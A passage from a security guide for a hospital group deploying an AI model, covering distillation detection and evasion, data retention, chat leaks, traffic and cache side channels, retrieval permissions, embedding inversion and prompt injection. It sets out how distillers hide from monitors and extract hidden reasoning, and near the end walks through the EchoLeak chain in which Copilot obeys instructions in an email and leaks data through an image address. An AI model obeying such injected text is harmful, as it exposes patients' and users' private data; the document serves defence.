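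Per-account request limits fail for the same reason. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, which many programmers would exceed in a few weeks. If a provider allowed each account 100 requests a day, the network could still collect 16 million answers in a week. A much lower limit would mostly restrict honest customers.

The advisory suggests watching for accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage immediately, and groups of accounts whose details change together, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Checking for these signs should catch careless operators, but careful ones can make detection harder by adding pauses and starting slowly, which makes the copying take longer.

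### What traffic monitoring can catch

If no single account looks odd, a provider can check queries in batches. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measure how far a batch of recent traffic has shifted from a reference set of ordinary queries.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested this method and several others on a public log of about one million real chat queries, treating each network address as an account. Khilar added 50 simulated attackers to a week's traffic. Together they sent about 1,640 queries, but individually they sent no more than typical users. The best early detector looked for a group of accounts that all kept returning to the same topics, and compared that group with the most distinctive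 groups of ordinary users in earlier weeks. The table shows the share of weeks in which each method caught the attackers.

| What the attackers sent | Khilar's group detector | Liu and colleagues' method | Monitors of single accounts and similar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 93% | 60% | 1% or less |
| Generated coding problems | 62% | 32% | 0% |
| Generated prompts on many topics | 1% | 1% | 0% |
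| Real users' prompts, chosen at random | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| False alarms (target 1%) | 0.7% | 11.6% | 2.9% to 7.5% |

Attackers can hide by padding their accounts with ordinary questions, which cut the group detector's success rate to 21% to 24%. Khilar then tried a version that ignored how unusual each account was and checked only whether accounts deviated in the same direction. In a final test on 17 weeks of traffic not used in the design, this version caught padded campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks.

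Hiding also makes the copying less effective. Khilar trained a small student model on 3,000 queries from each kind of campaign and tested it on school-level maths problems. The campaigns that escaped every detector gave the student at most 42% of the improvement it got from an easily detected one. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much a distiller loses by hiding, but it covers only one skill and a student that initially lacked it.

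An attacker who wants to be nearly invisible can send real users' questions and choose slightly more of the useful ones. Let p be the share of ordinary queries that would be useful, n the number of queries the attacker sends, and α the monitor's false-alarm rate. Even if the provider already knows which accounts to watch, the attacker can slip in about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

useful queries beyond the pn that ordinary users would have sent. With p at 1.48%, α at 1% and twelve weeks of 1,640 queries, that is 51 extra queries on top of about 291. Sending four times as many queries only doubles the extra number. A provider that doesn't know which accounts to watch will miss more than this.

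The experiment made detection easier because the 50 attackers made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts each week, whereas a large provider might have 50 among 100,000. When attackers made up 2.5% or less of the accounts, Khilar found no usable detector. The monitor could also learn to classify attackers' traffic as normal if they increased it slowly.

Some distillers use real users' questions instead of inventing their own. Anthropic has said that someone routed questions from users of Moonshot's Kimi models to Claude, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Because real people asked those questions for their own purposes, the text may contain nothing that distinguishes them from other customers' questions.

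This kind of monitoring also flags honest customers. When Khilar had groups of 3 or 10 accounts run a standard set of maths problems, as a company might before buying, the detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as for distillation. A hospital that tries the group's model on 2,000 standard cases before signing a contract would look much the same. The provider should therefore call a flagged customer before deciding on a ban.

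### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can hide a model's reasoning or show customers only a summary, but distillers have still tried to get it. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning from the output it could see.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the main changes. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read reasoning that newer ones produced, so a distiller can't give a protected transcript to an older model and ask for a readable copy. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the request can use the resulting transcript. Two classifiers also look for requests meant to extract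 the reasoning, and Anthropic bans some networks of accounts within two hours of a campaign's start.

The estimate counts only reasoning tokens that Anthropic knows distillers extracted from its own platform, so it would leave out any campaign that went unnoticed or moved to another provider. Distillers can still train on final answers, which are less valuable but which a provider can't hide from paying customers.

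Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate is the share of honest requests blocked, a similar filter could block up to 20 of the hospital group's 20,000 daily answers. On a day when nobody tried to distill the model, every blocked request would be honest. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated probing expensive but may annoy customers whose honest requests are blocked. Some developers have had to change their software to fit the new rules on reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also has a drawback in medicine, because a doctor may want to see why the model flagged a particular drug.

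### Worse answers for suspects

The advisory recommends quietly giving suspected distillers less useful answers, for example with shallower reasoning or an inconsistent style, or switching them to a weaker model. Telling them would let them move to another account. SecureWorld warns that honest heavy users may wonder whether they are getting degraded answers too. The agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told of changes.

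Researchers have also designed ways to alter every answer so that customers barely notice but models trained on the answers learn less. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) examined one of these methods, antidistillation sampling, and found that whether it counts as effective depends on how many queries attackers can make, what other data they have, and how they can use the API. Before relying on a defence, a provider should check what kind of attacker it was tested against.

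The hospital group shouldn't secretly degrade answers. If it wrongly suspects a customer of copying the model, a doctor could send a patient home with a worse letter. The group can instead refuse the request openly or suspend the account.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark won't prevent copying, but it may help to prove it afterwards. In a well-known design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues from 2023, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into two halves, green and red, at every step. The model slightly favours green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count them. If g of n tokens are green, the score is

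z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Text without the watermark would reach a score of 4 only about once in 30,000 tries. If 56% of the tokens are green, about 1,100 tokens are enough to reach that score. A student trained on watermarked answers may pick up a faint preference for green tokens. If its text is 51% green, the investigator needs about 40,000 tokens, which is still practical to collect from a model that anyone can query. The investigator could not collect text from a student that a competitor uses only internally.

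The copier can weaken the watermark by having another model reword the answers or by mixing in other data. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes work at the University of Science and Technology of China on making distillation harder to detect, and says that hiding the model's origin was an explicit goal in at least one case. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of distillation defences, points out that a watermark also doesn't reduce the quality of the copy.

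US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that officials are finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The Treasury didn't explain what the watermarks were, according to Eden AI (2026), so outsiders can't check the claim or rule out an innocent explanation. For example, models often pick up phrases, and even the names of other models, from text on the web.

A fingerprint is a pattern deliberately added to a model's answers to identify the model. The hospital group could have its model use an unusual but harmless phrase for follow-up appointments in its letters, with a different phrase for each customer. If a competitor's model used one of these phrases far more often than comparable models did, the group would have evidence of copying and a good idea of which account the answers came from. The fingerprint has to appear in ordinary letters, because the student won't learn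 a secret response to a special prompt unless the distiller happens to send that prompt. But appearing in ordinary letters also makes the fingerprint easier for the distiller to notice and remove. The group should never use a drug or a dose as a fingerprint.

### Sharing indicators between providers

A distiller who spreads requests over several providers may not look suspicious to any one of them. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as details of suspicious accounts and networks, with other developers, cloud companies and authorities, and the advisory asks the whole industry to do the same. Khilar's results suggest that a tip can help more than a better detector. Given 30% of the accounts in a campaign, the monitor recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. The test was favourable, because Khilar set the threshold with hindsight and knew the campaign's size.

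Indicators go out of date quickly because operators strip identifying data from requests and switch routes when a provider blocks them. SecureWorld points out that the advisory also doesn't settle who would run the exchange or what legal protection its members would have. Those members would also be competitors. An article in Just Security argues that private technical defences have not been enough and that the US should impose sanctions.

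The hospital group has a simpler problem than Anthropic, because it sells to hospitals that it can visit and name in a contract. It also knows roughly how many letters each one should need. If a customer discharges 60 patients a day, a daily limit of 60 letters, with some room for redrafts, would hardly affect its doctors, but collecting 50,000 letters at that rate would take more than two years. Several dishonest customers working together could go faster, and someone with a stolen account would use up part of an honest hospital's allowance before anyone noticed. The group can enforce the limit by counting requests, but to look for suspicious topics it would have to keep and analyse the prompts, which contain other hospitals' patient records.

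## Protecting the text and files that users submit

A hospital that submits patients' records to the group needs to know how many copies of each prompt exist, who can read them and when they are deleted.

### Where one prompt goes

Suppose a doctor at a customer hospital pastes a patient's record into the group's website and asks for a summary. Her browser may save a draft, and browser extensions may be able to read the page. The browser then encrypts the prompt and sends it, and the first machine to decrypt it may belong to a supplier. OpenAI, for example, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses.

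The group's application writes the prompt to a log, saves it in the doctor's chat history and passes it to the model. Software that monitors for abuse saves another copy in its own log, where a human reviewer may read it. If the request fails, an analytics supplier may receive the prompt in the error report. Backups copy the logs and the chat history overnight. If the doctor rates the answer, the exchange may also enter a feedback store and later a training set. The summary contains much of the same information, and the group may store it in all the same places.

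| Place | What the group or its customer can choose | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's device | Replace identifying details before sending | Software misses some details, and the model may need others |
| Application log | Record the time, account and length, but not the text | Engineers can't reproduce some faults |
| Chat history | Delete it after a week | Doctors can't return to older conversations |
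| Abuse monitoring | Keep the log briefly, or in storage the customer controls | Slow misuse is harder to spot, or the customer pays for storage |
| Human reviewers | Send alerts to the customer's own staff | The customer has to train and pay them |
| Analytics suppliers | Strip the text from fault reports | Faults take longer to find |
| Backups | Leave prompts out, or delete them on the same date as the originals | A failure may destroy the chat history |
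| Training sets | Exclude prompts and feedback | The model learns less from real use |

The number of prompts an intruder could copy at any moment is roughly the number an organization receives each day multiplied by the number of days it keeps them. At 20,000 prompts a day, a seven-day log holds 140,000, a 30-day log holds 600,000, and a five-year archive holds about 36.5 million.

A redaction program on the hospital's computer can replace the patient's name with a code and restore the name when the answer arrives. As with masked training notes, the remaining details can still identify him. Running an open-weight model inside the hospital avoids creating copies at the provider, but the hospital then has to buy the hardware, install security fixes and protect its own logs, and it may have to accept a weaker model. With confidential computing, the hospital still sends the prompt to an outside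 machine, but the technology is meant to hide it from the machine's operator.

Some customers pay to keep their data in a particular region. OpenAI charges 10% extra for this on eligible models released since 5 March 2026. Keeping data in one region can satisfy a legal requirement about location, but it doesn't reduce the number of copies.

### What large providers keep

How long submitted text is kept depends as much on the product as on the company. Anthropic normally deletes prompts sent through its API within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* If a doctor pastes a patient's record into a personal account and has allowed training on her chats, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?* Google kept Gemini chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even after users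 deleted them (Google, 2025). In the business version of Gemini, the customer's administrator can set the period.

| Product | Usual retention | What can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some files and conversations until the customer deletes them | Legal duties; preventing harm |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Two years if software flags the exchange; five years if the customer sends feedback on it |
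| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Five years if the user allows training; two years if software flags the chat |
| Gemini, personal accounts (March 2025 rules) | 72 hours with activity saving off | Three years if a human reviewer has seen the chat |
| Gemini, business accounts | The administrator's choice; 72 hours with history off | The administrator can choose to keep chats indefinitely |

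The exceptions are easy to trigger. If a doctor marks one of Claude's summaries as wrong, Anthropic may keep a copy of the chat for five years instead of 30 days. If she later stops allowing Anthropic to train on her chats, that doesn't remove them from models it has already trained, and those models may have memorized parts of what she wrote.

Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI must approve each customer, and the arrangement doesn't cover every feature. OpenAI still keeps uploaded files, saved conversations and batch jobs until the customer deletes them, and data sent to outside tools is subject to the rules of the companies that run them. Encrypted intermediate results can also stay on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours.

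OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse so that staff can review them, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). US law requires providers to report such material. A children's hospital that submits photographs of injuries should ask who sees an image that the software wrongly flags.

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for those models. Anthropic's reason was that someone can spread an attack over many sessions and accounts, so that no single request looks harmful. That is plausible, since distillation campaigns work in much the same way. But many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept.

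In August, OpenAI previewed a system that would run automated monitoring on prompts the customer stores and send OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of any alert. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic announced a similar system in September after pushback from businesses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and their own staff review the alerts. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage.

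Both designs remove a copy that the provider's staff could read, but the customer has to guard its own log, and the provider's software still has to read the prompts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers zero retention on Fable models during the transition, for internal business use only, and the company can withdraw it. OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for zero retention after giving written notice. In some of those cases, its staff may read prompts that its software has flagged.

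### Pasted secrets, open databases and public links

In spring 2023 Samsung allowed engineers in its chip business to use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, staff had pasted in confidential source code to fix it and a transcript of an internal meeting to write the minutes. Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools from company devices that May.

Harmonic Security, which sells software to prevent this kind of leak, later examined a million prompts and 20,000 files that people sent to AI tools between April and June 2025. It classed 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files as sensitive. The firm chose its own definition of "sensitive" and benefits from a high figure. Still, the gap between files and prompts makes sense, because someone who uploads a spreadsheet seldom checks every row.

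If a hospital bans AI services, staff may use them on their own phones, where the retention rules for consumer accounts apply and the hospital can't see what they paste. The hospital would probably do better to pay for an approved service, block the others on its network and use software that warns doctors before they send a patient's name.

Companies have also left stored chats open to strangers. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem.

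A year later, a much larger exposure came to light at Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A security researcher who goes by Harry could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*. He checked the scale on a sample of about 60,000 users, some of whom had asked about suicide.

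The database required a login, but its settings let anyone become a logged-in user and read other people's chats. Codeway, the app's developer, fixed the fault within hours of Harry's report on 20 January 2026, according to Хакер's *Приватные чаты пользователей приложения Chat & Ask AI попали в открытый доступ* (2026). Harry found the same fault in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he scanned. The model developers' retention limits didn't help these users, because Codeway kept its own copies of their chats.

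Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the 302.ai files exposed in August 2026 included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with birth dates and home addresses. Some logs came from a manufacturer's customer support chatbot, whose users had probably never heard of 302.ai. That autumn, the Fireworks breach, which began with stolen credentials, may have exposed conversations with Notion's AI. In all three 2026 cases, a company between the user and the model's developer held the exposed copies. The hospital should therefore ask for the name of every company its users' text passes through, and use two ordinary accounts to test whether one can open the other's chats.

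Users have published chats by accident too. ChatGPT's share button creates a web page that anyone with the address can open, and in 2025 OpenAI added a tick box that let search engines list the page. That July, the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared chats through Google, some of them very personal. OpenAI removed the option within days. In August, Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 shared chats with xAI's Grok, whose share button did not warn users that this could happen.

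A provider can require recipients to log in, make shared links expire and tell search engines to ignore the pages. Requiring a login prevents a colleague without an account from opening the link. The hospital group could leave out the sharing feature, since doctors already have approved ways to send each other records.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A court may also order a provider to keep or hand over chats. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in copyright lawsuits by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered most ChatGPT plans and ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or API customers with zero retention.

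OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. It also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named.

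The publishers separately asked for a sample of 120 million older chats, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to hand over only the chats in that sample that involved the publishers' work. The magistrate judge rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

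The court reasoned that even unrelated chats could help show whether ChatGPT competes with news articles, which matters for fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting use of the evidence protected those interests well enough. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

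Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business and API customers. OpenAI complied, with controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. If, hypothetically, one chat in a thousand still identified somebody after OpenAI had removed personal details, the sample of 20 million would contain 20,000 such chats.

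On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their articles (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations false and an attempt to invade users' privacy (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In August it urged the judge to reject the penalties, which could stop it from using the 20 million chats in its own defence (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). In early November both sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

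A court can therefore override a promise to delete data after 30 days. Zero retention protected API customers in this case because OpenAI had none of their prompts to preserve.

### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Even a provider that stores nothing can leak information through a side channel, meaning how its system behaves rather than what it outputs. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone who can watch encrypted traffic but not decrypt it can tell what a conversation is about. That person might work for an internet provider or a government, or use the same café Wi-Fi.

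Chat products usually send an answer in pieces, one token or a few at a time, so that users can start reading early. Encryption hides the letters but hardly changes the length:

encrypted size = original size + C

where C is a constant. A piece containing "warfarin" is therefore longer than one containing "no". The sequence of sizes, with the pauses between them, forms a pattern that software can learn.

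The two Microsoft researchers chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal. They asked each of 28 models 100 versions of that question, 100 times each, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and pauses, then tested them on unseen versions of the question. The score they used reaches 100% if a classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier for each model scored above 97% on 17 models and above 98% on 12 of those, although the paper's text puts all 17 above 98%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

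McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the attack would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. Let r be the share of target conversations that the classifier catches and f the share of unrelated ones that it wrongly flags. The share of its alarms that are correct is then

r / (r + 10,000 × f)

For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or project that all alarms would be correct when the classifier catches 20% of the targets. This requires a false-alarm rate of exactly zero, and their test was too small to show that. In several of their other results, 10.5% of alarms would be correct when the classifier catches 50% of the targets, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce. With that false-alarm rate, only 4.5% of alarms would be correct when the classifier catches 20% of the targets. They themselves advise reading the projection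 cautiously.

So the study is weak evidence that a government could pick out rare topics from a whole country's traffic. Someone watching one clinic has an easier task. With 100 unrelated conversations for each target, the same classifier would be right roughly 82% of the time.

The researchers tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because it resisted them:

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
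|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: add random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batching: send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Injection: add fake pieces at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

Batching worked much better on most of the other models in the simulation, but it doesn't guarantee protection. Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 91.2% against it. Random padding hides the length of a single word but doesn't change the timing.

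McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. By October, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while some others had declined or never replied. All the main measurements were made before those fixes, and the models tested are now old, so a buyer needs a test of the current service.

The hospital group has a simpler fix, because doctors don't need to see a discharge letter appear word by word. It can send each letter whole and pad it from about 2 kilobytes to a fixed 4 kilobytes. At 20,000 letters a day, the total would be 80 MB, which is under the 100 MB limit that protects the weights. Doctors would have to wait for the complete letter, and an observer could still see how long each one took unless the group released every letter after the same delay.

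### Learning what another customer asked from a fast reply

Another side channel comes from prompt caching. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything. To save computing power, many providers cache the intermediate results, so the next prompt with the same opening gets a faster reply. If all customers share the cache, a fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent that opening.

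A clerk at one hospital could try to find out whether a neighbour has been a patient at another hospital that uses the same AI service. He would send a prompt that begins with the neighbour's name, followed by the standard instructions for a discharge letter, and time the reply. A fast reply would suggest that the other hospital had already sent a prompt with the same opening and that the service had cached it. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used statistical tests of response times and found caches shared among all users at seven API providers, including OpenAI.

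That figure is a count of services, and an attacker's accuracy on a single guess may be much lower. The clerk's first attempt puts his guess into the cache, so later attempts are fast even if the guess was wrong, and he gets only one useful measurement until the entry expires. Suppose network delays vary with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. If a correct guess saves 50 milliseconds and the clerk uses a cut-off halfway between the two expected times, he will be wrong about 31% of the time. If a correct guess saves 300 milliseconds, he will be wrong about 0.1% of the time.

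A correct guess saves the most time when a short, guessable detail comes first and a long standard text follows. The group can reduce the risk by putting its instructions first and the patient's details last, because a wrong guess then gets nearly the same speed-up as a correct one.

Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this attack between customers. The group can do this by starting each customer's prompts with a secret random string unique to that customer, so that no two customers' prompts begin the same way. This keeps most of the benefit of caching, because each hospital can still reuse its own standard text.

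A provider can keep customers separate only if it can tell them apart. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether OpenRouter, a gateway that passes many users' requests to model providers, breaks this separation. If the gateway uses shared credentials, a provider might treat all those users as one organisation. A company that buys through a gateway should test both the gateway and the provider.

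### Questions for a provider

A policy page shows what a provider intends. A buyer handling patients' records needs something it can test or enforce.

| Question | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|
| Where do you store each prompt, and for how long? | A list covering every feature, supplier and backup, with deletion dates in the contract; records of actual deletions |
| What makes you keep a prompt longer? | Every exception in writing, including flags, feedback and legal demands; the number of the buyer's prompts now under each |
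| Who can read our prompts? | Access logs that the buyer can inspect; encryption keys that only the buyer holds |
| Do you train on prompts or ratings? | A contract term that covers both, and an auditor's check of what entered the training set |
| Can one customer open another's chats? | A recent outside test of the live product; the buyer's own attempt with two accounts |
| Can staff publish a chat? | A setting that turns sharing off, and a test link that no longer opens |
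| What happens if a court wants our data? | A duty to notify the buyer where the law allows; technical proof of zero retention for the features in use |
| Can someone infer a topic from our traffic? | A recording of the buyer's own encrypted traffic, showing fixed sizes or batches; results of an attack on the current version |
| Do customers share a cache? | A timing test with two unrelated accounts |

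To test for a shared cache, the buyer sends a long random prompt from one account and then sends it again from the other. The buyer then compares the second reply time with the reply time for a random prompt of the same length that neither account has sent. Repeating this a couple of hundred times, with new text each time, should reveal a shared cache if there is one.

It is harder to check from outside whether the buyer's prompts are used for training. The buyer could plant an invented patient in its prompts, as the group does in its training notes, and later ask a new model about that patient. A correct answer would be strong evidence of reuse, but a wrong one would prove little.

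An auditor's certificate helps only if it covers the product the buyer will use and if the auditor tested deletion instead of just reading the policy. The contract should also require notice before any change in data retention and let the buyer stay on an older model in the meantime. If the service can browse or send messages, the buyer should test separately for prompt injection, since hidden instructions in a document could make the model send a patient's record elsewhere.

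## Stopping retrieval systems and agents from sending data out

Retrieval, which adds relevant passages from a store of documents to the model's prompt, takes five steps:

1. Software splits each document into passages of, say, 150 words.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents the passage's meaning.
3. A vector database stores the vectors, along with the passages or links to them.
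4. When a doctor asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector.
5. The database finds the closest stored vectors, and the software copies their passages into the prompt.

A common measure of closeness compares the question's vector q with a passage's vector d:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. In a toy example with three numbers per vector, a question about blood pressure tablets might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a passage about the drug ramipril (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and a passage about parking (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The question's similarity is 0.98 to the ramipril passage and 0.28 to the parking passage, so the software fetches the ramipril passage.

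### Answers from files the user may not open

The indexing software usually needs an account that can read every document. If the software stores passages without recording who is allowed to open the originals, anyone who can ask a question can get answers from any document. A cardiology nurse who isn't allowed to open psychiatric notes could ask why a patient missed an appointment and get an answer from a psychiatrist's note.

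Retrieved passages are separate records, unlike facts memorized in the weights, so conventional access control works on them. Each passage should carry its document's access list, and the database should search only the passages that the user may read. Instructing the model not to reveal restricted passages is no substitute, because by then they are already in the prompt. The access lists in the index are also copies, and they go out of date. If the nurse changes wards on Monday and the index updates on Friday, she keeps her old access for four days unless the software checks her permissions in the record system each time she asks a question. The group can test these controls by putting an invented patient's record in a restricted folder and asking about him every day from an account without access.

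An assistant can follow permissions correctly and still expose sensitive information. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's emails and files, shows employees only what they already have permission to see. But forgotten public links and oversized groups often give people access to files that nobody meant to show them. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity argues that companies used to rely on the effort of searching to deter curious staff, and that this effort doesn't deter agents. Microsoft also fixed a bug that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential despite data protection policies.

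Many companies seem to deploy AI tools without first checking permissions thoroughly. Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and Britain. According to ITWeb's *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, 76% had deployed or piloted AI tools that read Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions beforehand. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, gives the 43% as a share of organisations that already use agents in Microsoft 365, so it isn't clear which group the figure describes.

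### Rebuilding text from vectors

An attacker who steals embedding vectors can reconstruct the text they were made from, even though the vectors look meaningless to a person. An organisation that deletes the text but keeps the vectors may therefore still hold personal data without realising it. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with a method called vec2text in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. One model guesses the text from the vector. A second model compares the guess's own vector with the stolen one and repeatedly revises the text to bring the two vectors closer. In the best setting, this recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

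Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried the same method on two newer commercial embedding models and an older open-weight one. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how many texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

| Embedding model | Health prompts | General prompts | Wikipedia text |
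|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% | 14.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| GTR-base (open-weight) | 14.8% | 11.1% | 9.0% |

The health prompts were questions and instructions for a chatbot, some with stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", so a doctor's remark about one woman's drinking would probably be harder to recover word for word. But Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of revision, and an attacker doesn't need every word to be right. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which isn't much of an obstacle for a criminal group.

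Newer attacks need less preparation. Vec2text requires about five million pairs of texts and vectors for each embedding model it targets. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that works on any embedding model without separate training. On the Enron emails, its leakage rate was above 80% for every model tested. This rate measures how much information was recovered, not whether the exact wording was. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares such attacks and finds that all of them need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Anyone can buy access to a commercial embedding model, so this requirement does little to protect a hospital that uses one.

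Adding a small amount of random noise to each vector may stop a basic attack, but Morris and colleagues warned that an attacker might train on noisy vectors, and that even a garbled reconstruction could reveal a patient's treatment. Multiplying every vector by a secret number doesn't protect them. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can cancel the number by rescaling each vector to a standard length. The hospital should therefore give vectors the same access controls and deletion dates as the notes. If the woman with chest pain asks for her record to be deleted, staff have to delete her vectors too.

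### Instructions hidden in data

Retrieval and agents also expose the model to text written by strangers. The model receives the operator's rules, the doctor's question and the retrieved email as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow an instruction in any of them. A well-written database program avoids this problem by keeping commands separate from data. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The attacker can do this by sending the hospital an email, without breaking into its systems.

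Developers can tell the model to ignore instructions in emails, or put labels around outside text. Both lower the odds of a successful attack, but an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways and needs only one version to work. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sets out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the system can read private data;
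- it reads text that an attacker could have written;
- it can send information to a place the attacker can see.

Data can leave a system without being emailed. When an app loads an image from a website, it sends the site the image's address, which can contain private data such as a diagnosis. Removing any one condition prevents this theft, although injected text may still make the model give a wrong answer. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals, and not only researchers, are now developing injection tools aimed at agents.

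### EchoLeak and ReLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the route:

1. The attacker sends an employee a harmless-looking email, with instructions worded as if for a human reader. Microsoft's injection detector misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
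3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter removes ordinary outside links but misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's app loads the image automatically. The app blocks unknown sites, so the attack sends the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passes it on to the attacker's server.

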